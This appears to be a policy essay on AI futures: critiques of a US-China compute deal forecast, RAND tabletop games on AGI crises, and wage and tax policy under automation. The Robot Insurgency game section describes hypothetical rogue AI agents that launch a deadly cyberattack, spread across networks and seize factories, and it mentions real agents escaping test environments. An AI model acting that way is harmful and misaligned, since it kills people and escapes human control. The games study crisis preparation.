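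Davidson mainly doubts that a government would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking. Here the same fear would stop the victim from carrying out the threat, since destroying the cheat's data centres means losing its own. China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. In the story, it has more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much in the reserves that would survive. Davidson suggests limiting the number of chips first and letting capability grow through better software, because governments can add data centres later but are unlikely to agree to demolish them. The drawback is that new software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

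Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if three things are true: fast growth brings large benefits, verification is reliable, and the threat of destruction is reliable. If each has an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 51%.

Other assumptions are political. The authors simply wrote the American leaders to make wise choices throughout, while China acts in its own interest and signs the deal because it is losing the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* replies that China may not fall behind, or may not believe that it has. One of the forecast's authors conceded that this would significantly undermine the case for China wanting a deal, but added that the Americans would then want a deal more.

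The same critique points out that the plan describes in detail how each country could destroy the other's computing power, but not how the two would settle a dispute about what to allow. In the one dispute the plan narrates, over a Chinese advance in 2031, the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until they agree on a ban. The author's reply was that even this would be better than the present situation, and that anyone with a better procedure should propose it. That is a reasonable answer from a researcher, but a government would want the procedure before giving a rival the power to damage its economy.

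### What the detail is worth

The critic found that gap because the authors had written the scene. If a policy paper had said that "the parties will consult", few readers would have noticed the gap. Dates and figures help in the same way. Davidson could calculate the danger of a collapse only because the authors had published how fast computing power would grow.

Detail also makes a story more persuasive while making it less likely. "China signs a deal in 2029 because it is losing the race" is easier to picture than "China signs a deal", but it can't be more probable, because it is one of the ways in which China might sign. Over a whole story the effect is large. Suppose there are ten steps and each has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is

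$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$$

A reader who finds every step convincing may believe the whole story, even though there is an 89% chance that at least one step goes differently. That figure depends heavily on how the steps are connected. If the first step has an 80% chance of happening, but its success raises the chance of each of the other nine to 95%, the whole story has a 50% chance. Plan A's chances therefore depend partly on whether a government that managed to sign the deal would also be likely to keep it.

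A story that follows the most likely outcome at every step also tends to place events too early. Suppose each of ten steps has a 70% chance of taking two months and a 30% chance of taking six. The story would last 20 months, but the average is 32. The gap arises because delays can be long, while a step can't take less than zero time. This may partly explain why events have lagged behind *AI 2027*.

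A forecast can be useful even when the whole story is unlikely, if readers judge its claims one at a time, as in the table. Policymakers have to judge a plan differently, by comparing it with the alternatives and asking what they would gain if it stopped halfway. For example, an agreed register of AI chips would help to enforce export controls even if nobody built a data centre in Mongolia. The authors have begun to work on smaller steps. In November 2026 they proposed verified disclosures of how companies divide up their computing power, which would not require a treaty with China.

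## Rehearsing a crisis in a tabletop game

*AI 2040* scripts how the American and Chinese presidents would react to each event. In a tabletop game, those decisions are left to players, who act as officials in an invented crisis while the organisers record their choices, their disagreements and what they wish they had prepared.

RAND has run many such games on AGI under the name "Day After". Girven, one of the researchers behind the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours. RAND's page *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. RAND had earlier used the method to study nuclear proliferation and then, in 1995, attacks on information systems. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers ran one exercise on such attacks six times in five months and refined their ideas between runs.

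### How a game runs

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which 10 to 16 players meet for two hours, with no preparation. They usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a security crisis. Each player argues for the interests of one post without imitating the person who holds it. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are today.

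The game has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news about the crisis and answers their questions. The players discuss what the government should aim for, consider options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and recommend a course to the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players reconsider their first decisions and make new ones. Some groups also "backcast", or ask what somebody could have done to prevent the crisis.

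Notetakers record the issues that decisions depend on, the capabilities that players want, and the "playbooks", or ready-made plans, that they lack. They also record needs that the discussion only implies. Analysts who watched the games then compare notes from several runs, so the published findings are partly the analysts' interpretation of what players meant.

RAND's games begin after the disaster because its researchers doubt that governments will deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises. They may well be right, but starting there limits what the games can teach about prevention, since the players never decide whether a company should release the system.

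### The Robot Insurgency game

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

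All four groups argued about the culprit, because each suspect called for a different response. Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and they would want to act in places such as the Taiwan Strait before China could exploit the chaos. If terrorists had done it, they would want a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system was acting by itself, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks, which a government could hardly ask for while mobilising against China.

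Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, and players called these "no-regret" options. They included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and not knowing made them favour more aggressive action, even if it caused further disruption.

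The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want. (AI agents have since got out of test environments in reality, on a far smaller scale.)

The groups now saw China as a partner instead of a suspect. All four considered international cooperation vital, including with Beijing, and wished the two governments had already set up a private channel for this kind of emergency. A group that had sent warships towards Taiwan in the first turn would have struggled to open one. The two-stage design is useful because it makes players face the consequences of a decision they made with poor information.

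The players also had no idea how to fight the agents. Their suggestions ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics and could wreck the systems the players were trying to save. They wanted an explanation of the agents' motives, without which it is hard to know whether threats or bargaining could work.

Two groups discussed the public at length. In the first turn, they wanted to prevent panic. In the second, some players thought that civilians should help, perhaps by destroying machines that might become dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes would smash equipment needed for the recovery. Neither group resolved this disagreement.

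Smith and colleagues list what the players lacked, and usually report how many of the four runs raised each point:

| What players wanted | Runs |
|---|---|
| Fast analysis of AI agents, to learn who or what is behind an attack | 4 |
| A way to shut down selected robots, vehicles and infrastructure | 4 |
| A means of attacking rogue AI agents | 4 |
| Backup systems for essentials such as finance, food and health care | 4 |
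| A private channel to China about rogue AI | 4 |
| Plans to keep developing AI for cyberdefence during an attack | 4 |
| Plans for communicating with the public | 2 |
| Communications that the agents could not have compromised | 1 |

The selective shutdown would be difficult because the government would need to know which machines are in use and work with the companies that make them, many of which are abroad. Some players thought the switches would have to be physical, because a compromised machine might ignore a command sent over the network. When two of the groups looked back at what could have been done earlier, they worried about how building such switches into so many products would affect security and civil rights.

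Fast analysis also depends on companies, since most people who understand advanced AI work for them. The government might have to rely on the developer of the rogue system to explain what went wrong.

Only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications. That may be the most important item in the table, because shutdowns, diplomacy and public messages all depend on working communications. The number of runs that raised a problem is a poor guide to how serious it is. That number is also easily lost in a summary. In their key takeaways, Smith and colleagues attribute the wish for secure communications to "many participants".

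### Other games in the series

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of a game called Two Moonshots. Players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says that it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support.

Here too, the players' advice depended on whether the technical claims were true, which they couldn't check. They often favoured more investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies, and some considered giving the companies access to classified data. Their advice also depended on the beliefs they arrived with. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who worried most about safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead in return for an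 understanding with Beijing. Players also disagreed about how much time they had, because they defined AGI differently. Those who thought it would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures.

A later game, Viral Uplift, had ten runs and 119 participants. In its scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues report in *Infinite Potential* (2026) that players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them.

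*Infinite Potential*, by Sytsma and three RAND colleagues (2026), covers the largest collection of games so far, 26 played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. The games used two scenarios, one about an economic crisis and the other about businesses and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers and that existing safety nets might not be enough. The paper concludes that the disruption could outpace "every tool the government currently has to respond".

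The games are weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs because the scenarios assume that advanced AI causes profound economic disruption. Players who warn of it are partly repeating what the organisers told them. The games are better evidence that people from quite different institutions don't think existing programmes would be enough if such disruption happened.

### What a game can and cannot show

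Games are a good way to find gaps in preparation. In the Robot Insurgency runs, players wanted to take the most vulnerable infrastructure offline but didn't know which infrastructure that was. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which didn't show what to disconnect first. One group of players is enough to find a gap like this, and a planner can check it after the game by asking the department whether a better list exists. The gap is worth fixing even if this particular crisis never happens, because an ordinary cyberattack would expose the same problem.

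A game can also reveal that nobody is responsible for a decision. Suppose the commerce secretary and the homeland security secretary each assume that the other can order a robot manufacturer to disable its products. Each department's written plan might look complete by itself, but the secretaries would discover the mistake when someone in the game asks who will sign the order.

But the games do little to help decide which gap to close first, because players, like experts in a survey, can ask for everything at once.

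A game also cannot show how likely a crisis is, however many times it is played. RAND's team emphasised loss of control over AI because the potential harm is very large, while accepting that it is unclear how it would happen. A government has to rely on forecasters to estimate the likelihood of a crisis, and forecasters have their own limitations.

Games are also a doubtful guide to what real officials would do. The players have two hours and no staff to consult, and their careers are not at stake. CNAS, a Washington think tank, told Congress that its tabletop exercises are "indicative" and not predictive, and that the results of an exercise run only once are preliminary. It therefore highlighted those observations from a war game that it could support with other games and analysis.

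Four runs are better than one, though still very few. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a channel to China. If the groups were a random sample of all the groups that might play, the true share wanting one could still be as low as 47%, since

$$0.47^4 \approx 0.05$$

If ten runs had produced the same result, the lower limit would rise to about 74%. The groups were not a random sample. Having many players doesn't help much either, because people in one room influence each other, so the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency provide something closer to four observations than to 50.

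### Who plays, and what the scenario suggests to them

Of those 50 people, 17 were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a great deal between runs:

| Run | Current or former officials | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth run is therefore by far the best evidence of how officials think, while the third mostly shows how junior analysts believe officials should think. When Smith and colleagues write that a point came up in two exercises, they don't say which two.

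RAND looked first for officials whose offices dealt with AI, then for people in national security agencies that AGI might affect, and then followed recommendations. This produces well-informed players but, like surveys of AI governance experts, favours people who already take AGI seriously. Two Moonshots shows how much the choice of players matters. If players' existing worries largely determine their advice, an organiser who invites more safety researchers will probably get more support for an agreement with China.

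The scenario influences players too. According to RAND's summary, the government in the first turn of Robot Insurgency is already considering military options and a shutdown of digital systems "to contain AI agents". Unsurprisingly, all four groups then discussed shutdowns. The second turn also gives players a certainty about the culprit that they might never have in reality, where agencies could still be arguing about it months later.

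A result is more convincing when it recurs in a game designed by a different organisation than when it recurs in another run of the same game. The Center for Strategic and International Studies built three games about a deadly cyberattack on the United States, which resemble the first turn of Robot Insurgency. Past governments had treated most cyberattacks as crimes or natural disasters, and the researchers wanted to know whether deaths would push policymakers towards stronger responses, including military force. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, 2025) reports that the games exposed dangerous confusion. The confusion in RAND's first turn is therefore probably not just a product of RAND's script.

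Some people who would face such a crisis have begun to rehearse for it. In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives played a game about Taiwan in which they weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately gaming out a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water, according to an Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026). If the companies keep their results private, governments won't learn which emergency measures they expect to take.

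### A game in which the players compete

In Intelligence Rising, a game created by academic researchers, players represent four or more rivals in a race to advanced AI, such as the United States, China, Google and Tencent, rather than sitting on one committee. What one side does creates the next problem for the others, so the game can show how a race might escalate. A RAND group, by contrast, faces the same second turn whatever it decided in the first.

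The organisers concluded that AI could badly destabilise societies well before it becomes radically transformative, and that only a few actors have much power to steer it, partly because developing it takes so much computing. Both conclusions are plausible, but the game begins with a race between a few powerful actors, so it can't provide much independent evidence for the second. The game is also meant both to explore possible futures and to make players aware of catastrophic risks, and a frightening session raises that awareness even if its events are far-fetched.

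Giving players more freedom also leaves more for the facilitator to decide, because the facilitator has to judge whether each move succeeds. In one AI race game, the player in charge of Alphabet, Google's parent company, broke an American-led agreement by researching a forbidden technology and then openly admitted it. The move surprised the facilitator, who made a ruling on the spot, and the rest of the game followed from that ruling. The facilitator wrote afterwards that dice should have determined whether the company could keep the work secret.

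### What an after-action report should disclose

An after-action report is the organisers' published account of a game. It should include the full briefings, the list of options, any changes between runs, how the organisers chose the players, and who declined to take part, so that readers can separate what the players contributed from what the organisers gave them. For each finding, it should include the number of runs in which it came up, the kind of people who played in those runs, and the disagreements that remained. Readers should also know who turned the notes into findings and who paid for the game.

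Smith and colleagues do fairly well by this standard. They publish the mix of players, explain the invitations and name their donors, who they say had no influence on the findings. They admit making small changes to the scenario and the options between runs, but don't say what the changes were, and they summarise the briefings without printing them. With these details missing, another team could stage a similar game but couldn't reproduce it exactly.

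Organisers can also combine a game with other sources. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) used five tabletop exercises, interviews and a literature review to study what businesses and civil society could do about AI risks. An interviewee who has shut down a power station, for example, can say whether a plan that sounded sensible in the game would work.

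Smith and colleagues propose giving players in RAND's next games some of what earlier groups lacked, such as the ability to identify the attacker quickly. So far, the games show only that people ask for this capability, not whether it changes what they decide. RAND could begin to test that by fixing the scenario in advance and randomly assigning groups to play with or without the capability.

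## Deciding how people get an income if AI does most of the work

Most households live mainly on wages. If AI could do most of the work, governments would need to know what would happen to wages in order to decide whether workers need help changing jobs or an income that does not depend on having a job. In economists' models, wages can rise enormously or collapse, depending on which tasks still need people, what it costs to have a machine do the rest, and how quickly companies build more machines.

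### Why wages could go either way

The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh built a model to study these questions in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). The model divides all work into tasks, from simple to complex. In it, machines can do the simpler tasks as well as people can, and they can do more complex ones as AI improves.

A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose there are $L$ workers and $K$ machines, and machines can do a share $a$ of all tasks. If the machines spread evenly over their tasks and the workers over the rest, output is

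$$Y = \left(\frac{K}{a}\right)^{a}\left(\frac{L}{1-a}\right)^{1-a}$$

Buyers in this version spend the same amount on every task, so workers receive a share $1-a$ of output and the wage is $(1-a)Y/L$. Once machines can do everything, a worker is worth the same as one more machine, and output is simply $K + L$. With 100 workers, the model gives:

| Stage | Tasks machines can do | Machines | Output | Wage | Labour share |
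|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 400 | 400 | 2 | 50% |
| Sudden automation | 80% | 400 | 500 | 1 | 20% |
| Investment catches up | 80% | 1,600 | 1,516 | 3 | 20% |
| Full automation | 100% | 1,600 | 1,700 | 1 | 6% |

When automation jumps to 80% of tasks before anyone builds more machines, all 100 workers end up in the remaining fifth of tasks. Output rises by a quarter, but the wage halves from 2 to 1. Once there are four times as many machines, human work becomes the bottleneck and the wage rises to 3, 50% higher than at the start. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, stays at 20%. Under full automation the wage falls back to 1, and building more machines does not raise it.

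Korinek and Suh reach the same conclusions in the full model. Wages can rise forever if there are always harder tasks for people to do and automation is slow enough for investment to keep up. Wages collapse if machines can do every task, and they can fall before then if automation outpaces investment.

The model assumes competitive markets, workers who switch tasks instantly and at no cost, and companies that can always build more machines. If land or energy runs short, its owners take more of the income and wages can fall further. The simple version also assumes that buyers don't care whether a person or a machine did the work, though they often do. In slides on monetary policy after AGI, Korinek treats the "human touch" as the bottleneck in an economy where machine-made goods keep getting cheaper. A nurse in such an economy could receive a smaller share of national income than today and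 still be able to buy far more.

The cost of computing limits pay for any task that a machine can do. Suppose some office work costs $100 when a person does it and $800 when an AI system does it. If the AI system's price fell to $40, few employers would keep paying a person $100.

The return on savings could be very high at the same time. In Korinek's slides, the interest rate in an AGI economy settles at

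$$r^* = A - \delta$$

where $A$ is what a machine produces in a year as a share of its cost, and $\delta$ is the share that wears out. If a machine produced 30% of its cost each year and 10% of it wore out, savings would earn 20%. That would make people with large savings rich very quickly and do nothing for people with none.

### What it would cost to keep AI as a tool

A government worried about wages might try to allow AI that helps workers and forbid AI that replaces them. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a RAND report, estimates how much this would reduce growth by simulating the economy from 2025 to 2045 under two scenarios. In one, AI consists only of specialised tools. In the other, AI agents do tasks at least as well as people and can copy themselves, so they can also join the research workforce and speed up invention.

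Averaged across the simulations, the economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than the one without them and is about 3.6 times as large by 2045. The median growth gap is 2.6 points, which over 20 years would make the economy only about 1.7 times as large. A minority of simulations with explosive growth therefore accounts for much of the average gain. The result depends most on how much computing power an agent needs to run and what share of investment goes into computing.

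Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and that the transition costs nothing. The model also compares total output and leaves out how that output is distributed. It gives a reasonable account of why companies and governments will be tempted to build agents, but a voter whose wage had fallen to the cost of running a machine would not gain from an economy 1.7 times as large unless somebody shared the proceeds.

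### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey on these questions of 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took each participant about eight hours. Participants forecast the American economy both overall and under scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, which were described much as they are in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%.

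The median forecasts for annual growth in 2045–2049 were as follows. The results combine the two groups of AI professionals.

| Group | Overall forecast | If progress is rapid | Likely range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

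If progress is rapid, economists also expect the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. AI would cause about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million lost jobs. The richest tenth of households would hold 80% of all wealth. Each of these big changes has a precedent. Growth was as fast after the Second World War, participation was as low before most women had paid jobs, and wealth was as concentrated before the war.

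The forecasts are surprisingly mild for a world in which machines outdo people at most tasks. Economists pointed to slow adoption, shortages of infrastructure and how long earlier technologies took to affect growth. They seem to expect something like the third row of the table of wages, where human work remains scarce enough to earn a wage. Published estimates vary far more. In Karger and colleagues' review of the literature, productivity grows by more than 18% a year and wages collapse in one model by Korinek, while Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term.

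Karger and colleagues found that these differences in long-run forecasts came more from what people expected at a given speed of AI progress than from the probabilities they gave each speed. They tested this by splitting the variation in the forecasts into those two parts.

An invented example shows why that can happen. Suppose two economists both expect 2% growth without rapid progress and 3.5% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their overall forecasts are 2.15% and 2.45%. Two others also expect 2% growth without rapid progress and agree that it has a 14% chance, but one thinks it would bring 2% growth and the other 8%. Their overall forecasts are 2% and 2.84%, a gap nearly three times as large as the first pair's.

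Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore not settle the argument about incomes. Researchers would need to study how companies adopt AI, which tasks delay the rest, and what displaced workers do next. The finding may partly reflect the survey's design, which defined progress by what AI can do and left respondents to make their own assumptions about adoption. A respondent who expected regulators to block capable AI would count as disagreeing about its economic effects.

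The economists are also a small group. Only about 3% of the experts invited, across all fields, completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers for experience and region, which had little effect on the main results, but reweighting can't correct for a greater interest in AI among people willing to spend eight hours discussing it.

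### Which policies people support

Of the economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee, under which the government employs anyone who wants work. The public supported all three. The economists' preference for retraining makes sense because they mostly expect plenty of jobs, but a government can learn little from it about what they would want if that forecast proved wrong.

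A much larger American poll also found broad support for intervention. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) tested 79 economic policies on 56,000 people, who read short arguments for and against each and then had to choose a side. Supporters outnumbered opponents for 61 of the policies, and the 12 most popular each had at least 70% support. Policies on training and jobs did best, while new taxes and public ownership did less well, perhaps because they were less familiar.

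CSAIP develops policies for sharing the gains from AI, so it has an interest in the result. However, the poll included opposing arguments, which makes it a more demanding test than most polls. Like the expert surveys on safety rules, the poll did not make respondents choose between policies.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. In an August 2026 update, they put these young workers' employment 19% below that of their peers but found no widespread displacement. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but that total employment had not discernibly fallen.

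Other evidence casts doubt on whether AI caused the decline. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and young Canadians were also finding fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) saw a decline like the American one, but it was not concentrated in the firms that had adopted generative AI. Comparing firms is a stronger test than comparing occupations, because a general slump in hiring would affect adopters and non-adopters alike. It isn't conclusive, because a firm that hasn't adopted AI may still hire fewer juniors if its customers now use AI to do the work themselves.

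Wages haven't fallen in the American sectors most exposed to AI, according to Davis (2026), cited by Karger and colleagues. This seems to conflict with a prediction by Alex Imas, who runs Google DeepMind's research on the economics of AGI and wrote in November 2026 that AI's effects will probably appear in wages before employment. But averages can hide a fall in wages when the mix of workers changes. If a firm has four senior staff on $100,000 and two juniors on $50,000, average pay is about $83,000. If the juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to $100,000 although nobody has had a raise.

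The small effects so far are also weak evidence that later ones will be gradual. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research in which up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession, when companies are already looking for savings. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, called for urgent preparation in July 2026. Acemoglu, despite his low estimate of AI's productivity gains, told Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief* that AI was likely to displace 10% of jobs within a decade.

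### How a richer country can run short of tax revenue

Most governments rely heavily on taxing wages. The following figures are an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose a country has a national income of 100 and a labour share of 60%. A 25% tax on wages raises

$$100 \times 0.60 \times 0.25 = 15$$

AI then increases national income to 150, but the labour share falls to 30%. The same tax now raises

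$$150 \times 0.30 \times 0.25 = 11.25$$

The country is half as rich again and its government has lost a quarter of its revenue. Now suppose the government wants to keep spending 15 and also give everyone an equal payment that costs 20 in total. It needs 35 and has 11.25, so it must find 23.75 from capital income, which is 70% of 150, or 105:

$$\frac{35 - 11.25}{105} \approx 23\%$$

That is lower than the existing tax rate on wages, so the payment looks affordable, but it may be too small. If the country has 100 people who all used to earn the same pay, each took home 0.45 after tax. The payment is 0.20, so someone who loses their job has less than half their old income. Replacing everyone's old take-home pay in full would cost 45 and raise the tax on capital income to about 46%.

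Higher tax rates may also discourage investment. In Korinek and Suh's model, investment brings wages back up after a burst of automation, so taxing capital heavily at that point could prolong the period of low pay. Once machines can do everything, extra machines no longer raise wages, and the main reason to encourage investment is that it gives the government more income to tax. The best tax rate may therefore be lower during the transition than after it, although the transition is when most people would be losing their jobs.

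Governments could tax spending instead. Rich owners would pay this tax on what they bought but not on what they reinvested, which could be most of their income in a fast-growing machine economy.

### Help that depends on finding another job

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven economic policies by their effects on people's agency and democratic power, their effects on welfare and resilience, their feasibility, and their durability across scenarios. Jacobs and Imas both work for Google DeepMind, whose parent company could have to pay some of the taxes they evaluate, though the DeepMind Institute says its essays express their authors' opinions, not Google's. The best-known proposals differ most clearly in durability, because each relies on something that advanced AI might remove.

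Retraining helps only if there are jobs for workers to move into. It is easy to introduce and popular with economists and the public, and it can work well when AI destroys some occupations and expands others. It fails in a future like the British Transformation Economy scenario, where there are too few jobs for the people who have lost theirs. Even when workers do find new jobs, retraining may not protect their pay. In the model behind the table of wages, every worker moves to a new task immediately and for free, but sudden automation still halves their pay.

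Wage insurance gives people who take a lower-paid job part of the difference in pay. If an accountant who earned $60,000 finds work at $40,000, a scheme that covers half the gap pays $10,000 a year for a limited time. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) studied an American wage insurance programme for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Only people aged 50 or over qualified, so they could compare workers just above and just below that age. According to Karger and colleagues, eligible workers were unemployed for 1.26 fewer quarters on average and earned over $18,000 more in total, and the scheme paid for itself.

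That is better evidence than exists for most AI policies, but it comes from a time when other employers were hiring. Wage insurance pays nothing to people who can't find a job, and it is expensive when everyone's pay falls at once. In the table's second row, covering half of each worker's loss would cost half the country's wage bill, so the government could not finance it from a tax on wages. A fund that collects premiums in good years would help with a short shock. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* works out the cost of one way to insure American workers against disruption.

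### Income that does not depend on a job

A universal basic income gives everyone cash whether or not they work, so it can support people even when there are no job openings, and they don't have to prove that AI caused their job loss. But if the government funds it by taxing wages, revenue falls as AI replaces workers and more people come to depend on the payments.

A negative income tax tops up low incomes and withdraws the money as people earn more, which makes it cheaper than paying everyone the same amount. For example, the government might pay $15,000 to somebody with no earnings and reduce the payment by 40 cents for each dollar a person earns. Somebody earning $20,000 would then receive $7,000, and somebody earning $37,500 would receive nothing. Payments rise automatically as wages fall, which is useful when nobody knows how far wages will fall. A Google DeepMind paper, also titled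 *Economic Policy for AGI*, compared 24 interventions and chose the negative income tax as the central policy in a "least regret" strategy, one that should do tolerably well whether AI causes mild disruption or the end of most work. The comparison used an automated system of several AI agents, so it is closer to a structured argument than to evidence of how people would respond.

The political objection to both schemes is that people who live on payments can't go on strike. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) describe the worry that democracy and the welfare state may have flourished partly because elites needed educated, healthy workers, and that support for these institutions could fade once elites no longer need those workers. They think this may be too fatalistic, since every developed country already makes large transfers to people who are old or disabled.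 That is a fair reply for now, but old people vote in societies that still depend on their children's work, and no country has yet supported a majority whose labour it did not need.

Basic income also doesn't change companies' decisions about whom to replace. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), companies automate more than is good even for their own combined profits, because a company that lays somebody off keeps the whole saving, while other companies bear most of the lost sales when that person stops buying things. A basic income or a tax on profits reduces the harm but doesn't change this incentive. Retraining and giving workers shares help partially, and only a tax on automation itself removes the problem.

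The result depends on a shortage of customers. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas and Trammell argued that a collapse in demand is unlikely because owners also spend or invest their profits. If owners order enough new data centres and factories, the economy can keep growing with fewer wage earners. That would sustain companies' sales but wouldn't replace the income of the people they had laid off.

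### Owning the machines or taxing them

People could instead own some of the capital. Trammell and Ho compare two ways to do this. In a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and distributes the dividends, as Alaska does. Under "universal basic capital", each citizen owns shares directly and can vote as a shareholder. Either gives people more control than a basic income, and the dividends keep arriving if a company moves abroad, while tax revenue may not.

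In the tax example, a fund that paid the whole universal payment of 20 out of capital income would need to own about 19% of the country's capital. The government would have to acquire that stake, and if it waits until AI is obviously profitable, the share price will already include the expected profits. *A Piece of the Machine*, by the British MP Liam Byrne (2026), proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build the machines as well as share the returns. This addresses the timing problem but exposes the public to losses if the fund backs the wrong companies.

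Public ownership also fails if the owners give it up. A future government could spend the fund, and citizens who are short of money could sell their shares cheaply. Rules could stop citizens from selling, but would leave a poor family with an asset it can't use in an emergency. Trammell and Ho point out that people could buy shares with a basic income if they wanted them. The case for having the state provide shares instead is strongest if many people would save too little, or if wide ownership protects everyone from a few very rich owners.

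Taxes on capital fail most often because capital moves or companies report their profits elsewhere. A tax on automation is hard to apply because an official has to decide whether a new program replaced a worker or helped one. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge that sellers would add to the bill for using AI models. AI use is easier to measure, but the surcharge would miss companies that run open-weight models on their own computers. It would also need constant adjustment because the price of AI is falling fast. A 10% surcharge on a $1 task raises 10 cents. If the price drops to 10 cents, the surcharge raises only one cent, while a fixed charge of 10 cents would double the price and discourage helpful uses of AI.

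These measures suit different sizes of shock. Anthropic has grouped policy ideas by how severe the effects of AI turn out to be, from training grants to sovereign wealth funds and new sources of revenue. A government could pass the larger measures in advance, to take effect if an indicator such as labour's share of national income falls far enough. It would have to start some of them much earlier, because a fund that begins buying shares after wages have collapsed has missed the years when it could have earned most.

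### When the profits go abroad

A country that imports its AI may lose wages to automation without being able to tax the resulting profits. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (80000_Hours, 2026), Leicht, an AI policy researcher, says that most countries without their own frontier models will by default bear the risks of AI and get few of the benefits.

In the tax example, suppose half of all capital income goes to foreign owners whom the government can't tax. It still needs to raise 23.75, but from 52.5 instead of 105, so the rate on domestic owners rises from 23% to about 45%. That gives them a strong reason to leave.

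A charge on AI use is more attractive to such a country than to the United States because the country can collect the money from local customers no matter where the seller reports its profits. Those customers would bear some of the cost through higher prices, and the seller's government might retaliate with tariffs, as the United States has threatened to do over digital services taxes.

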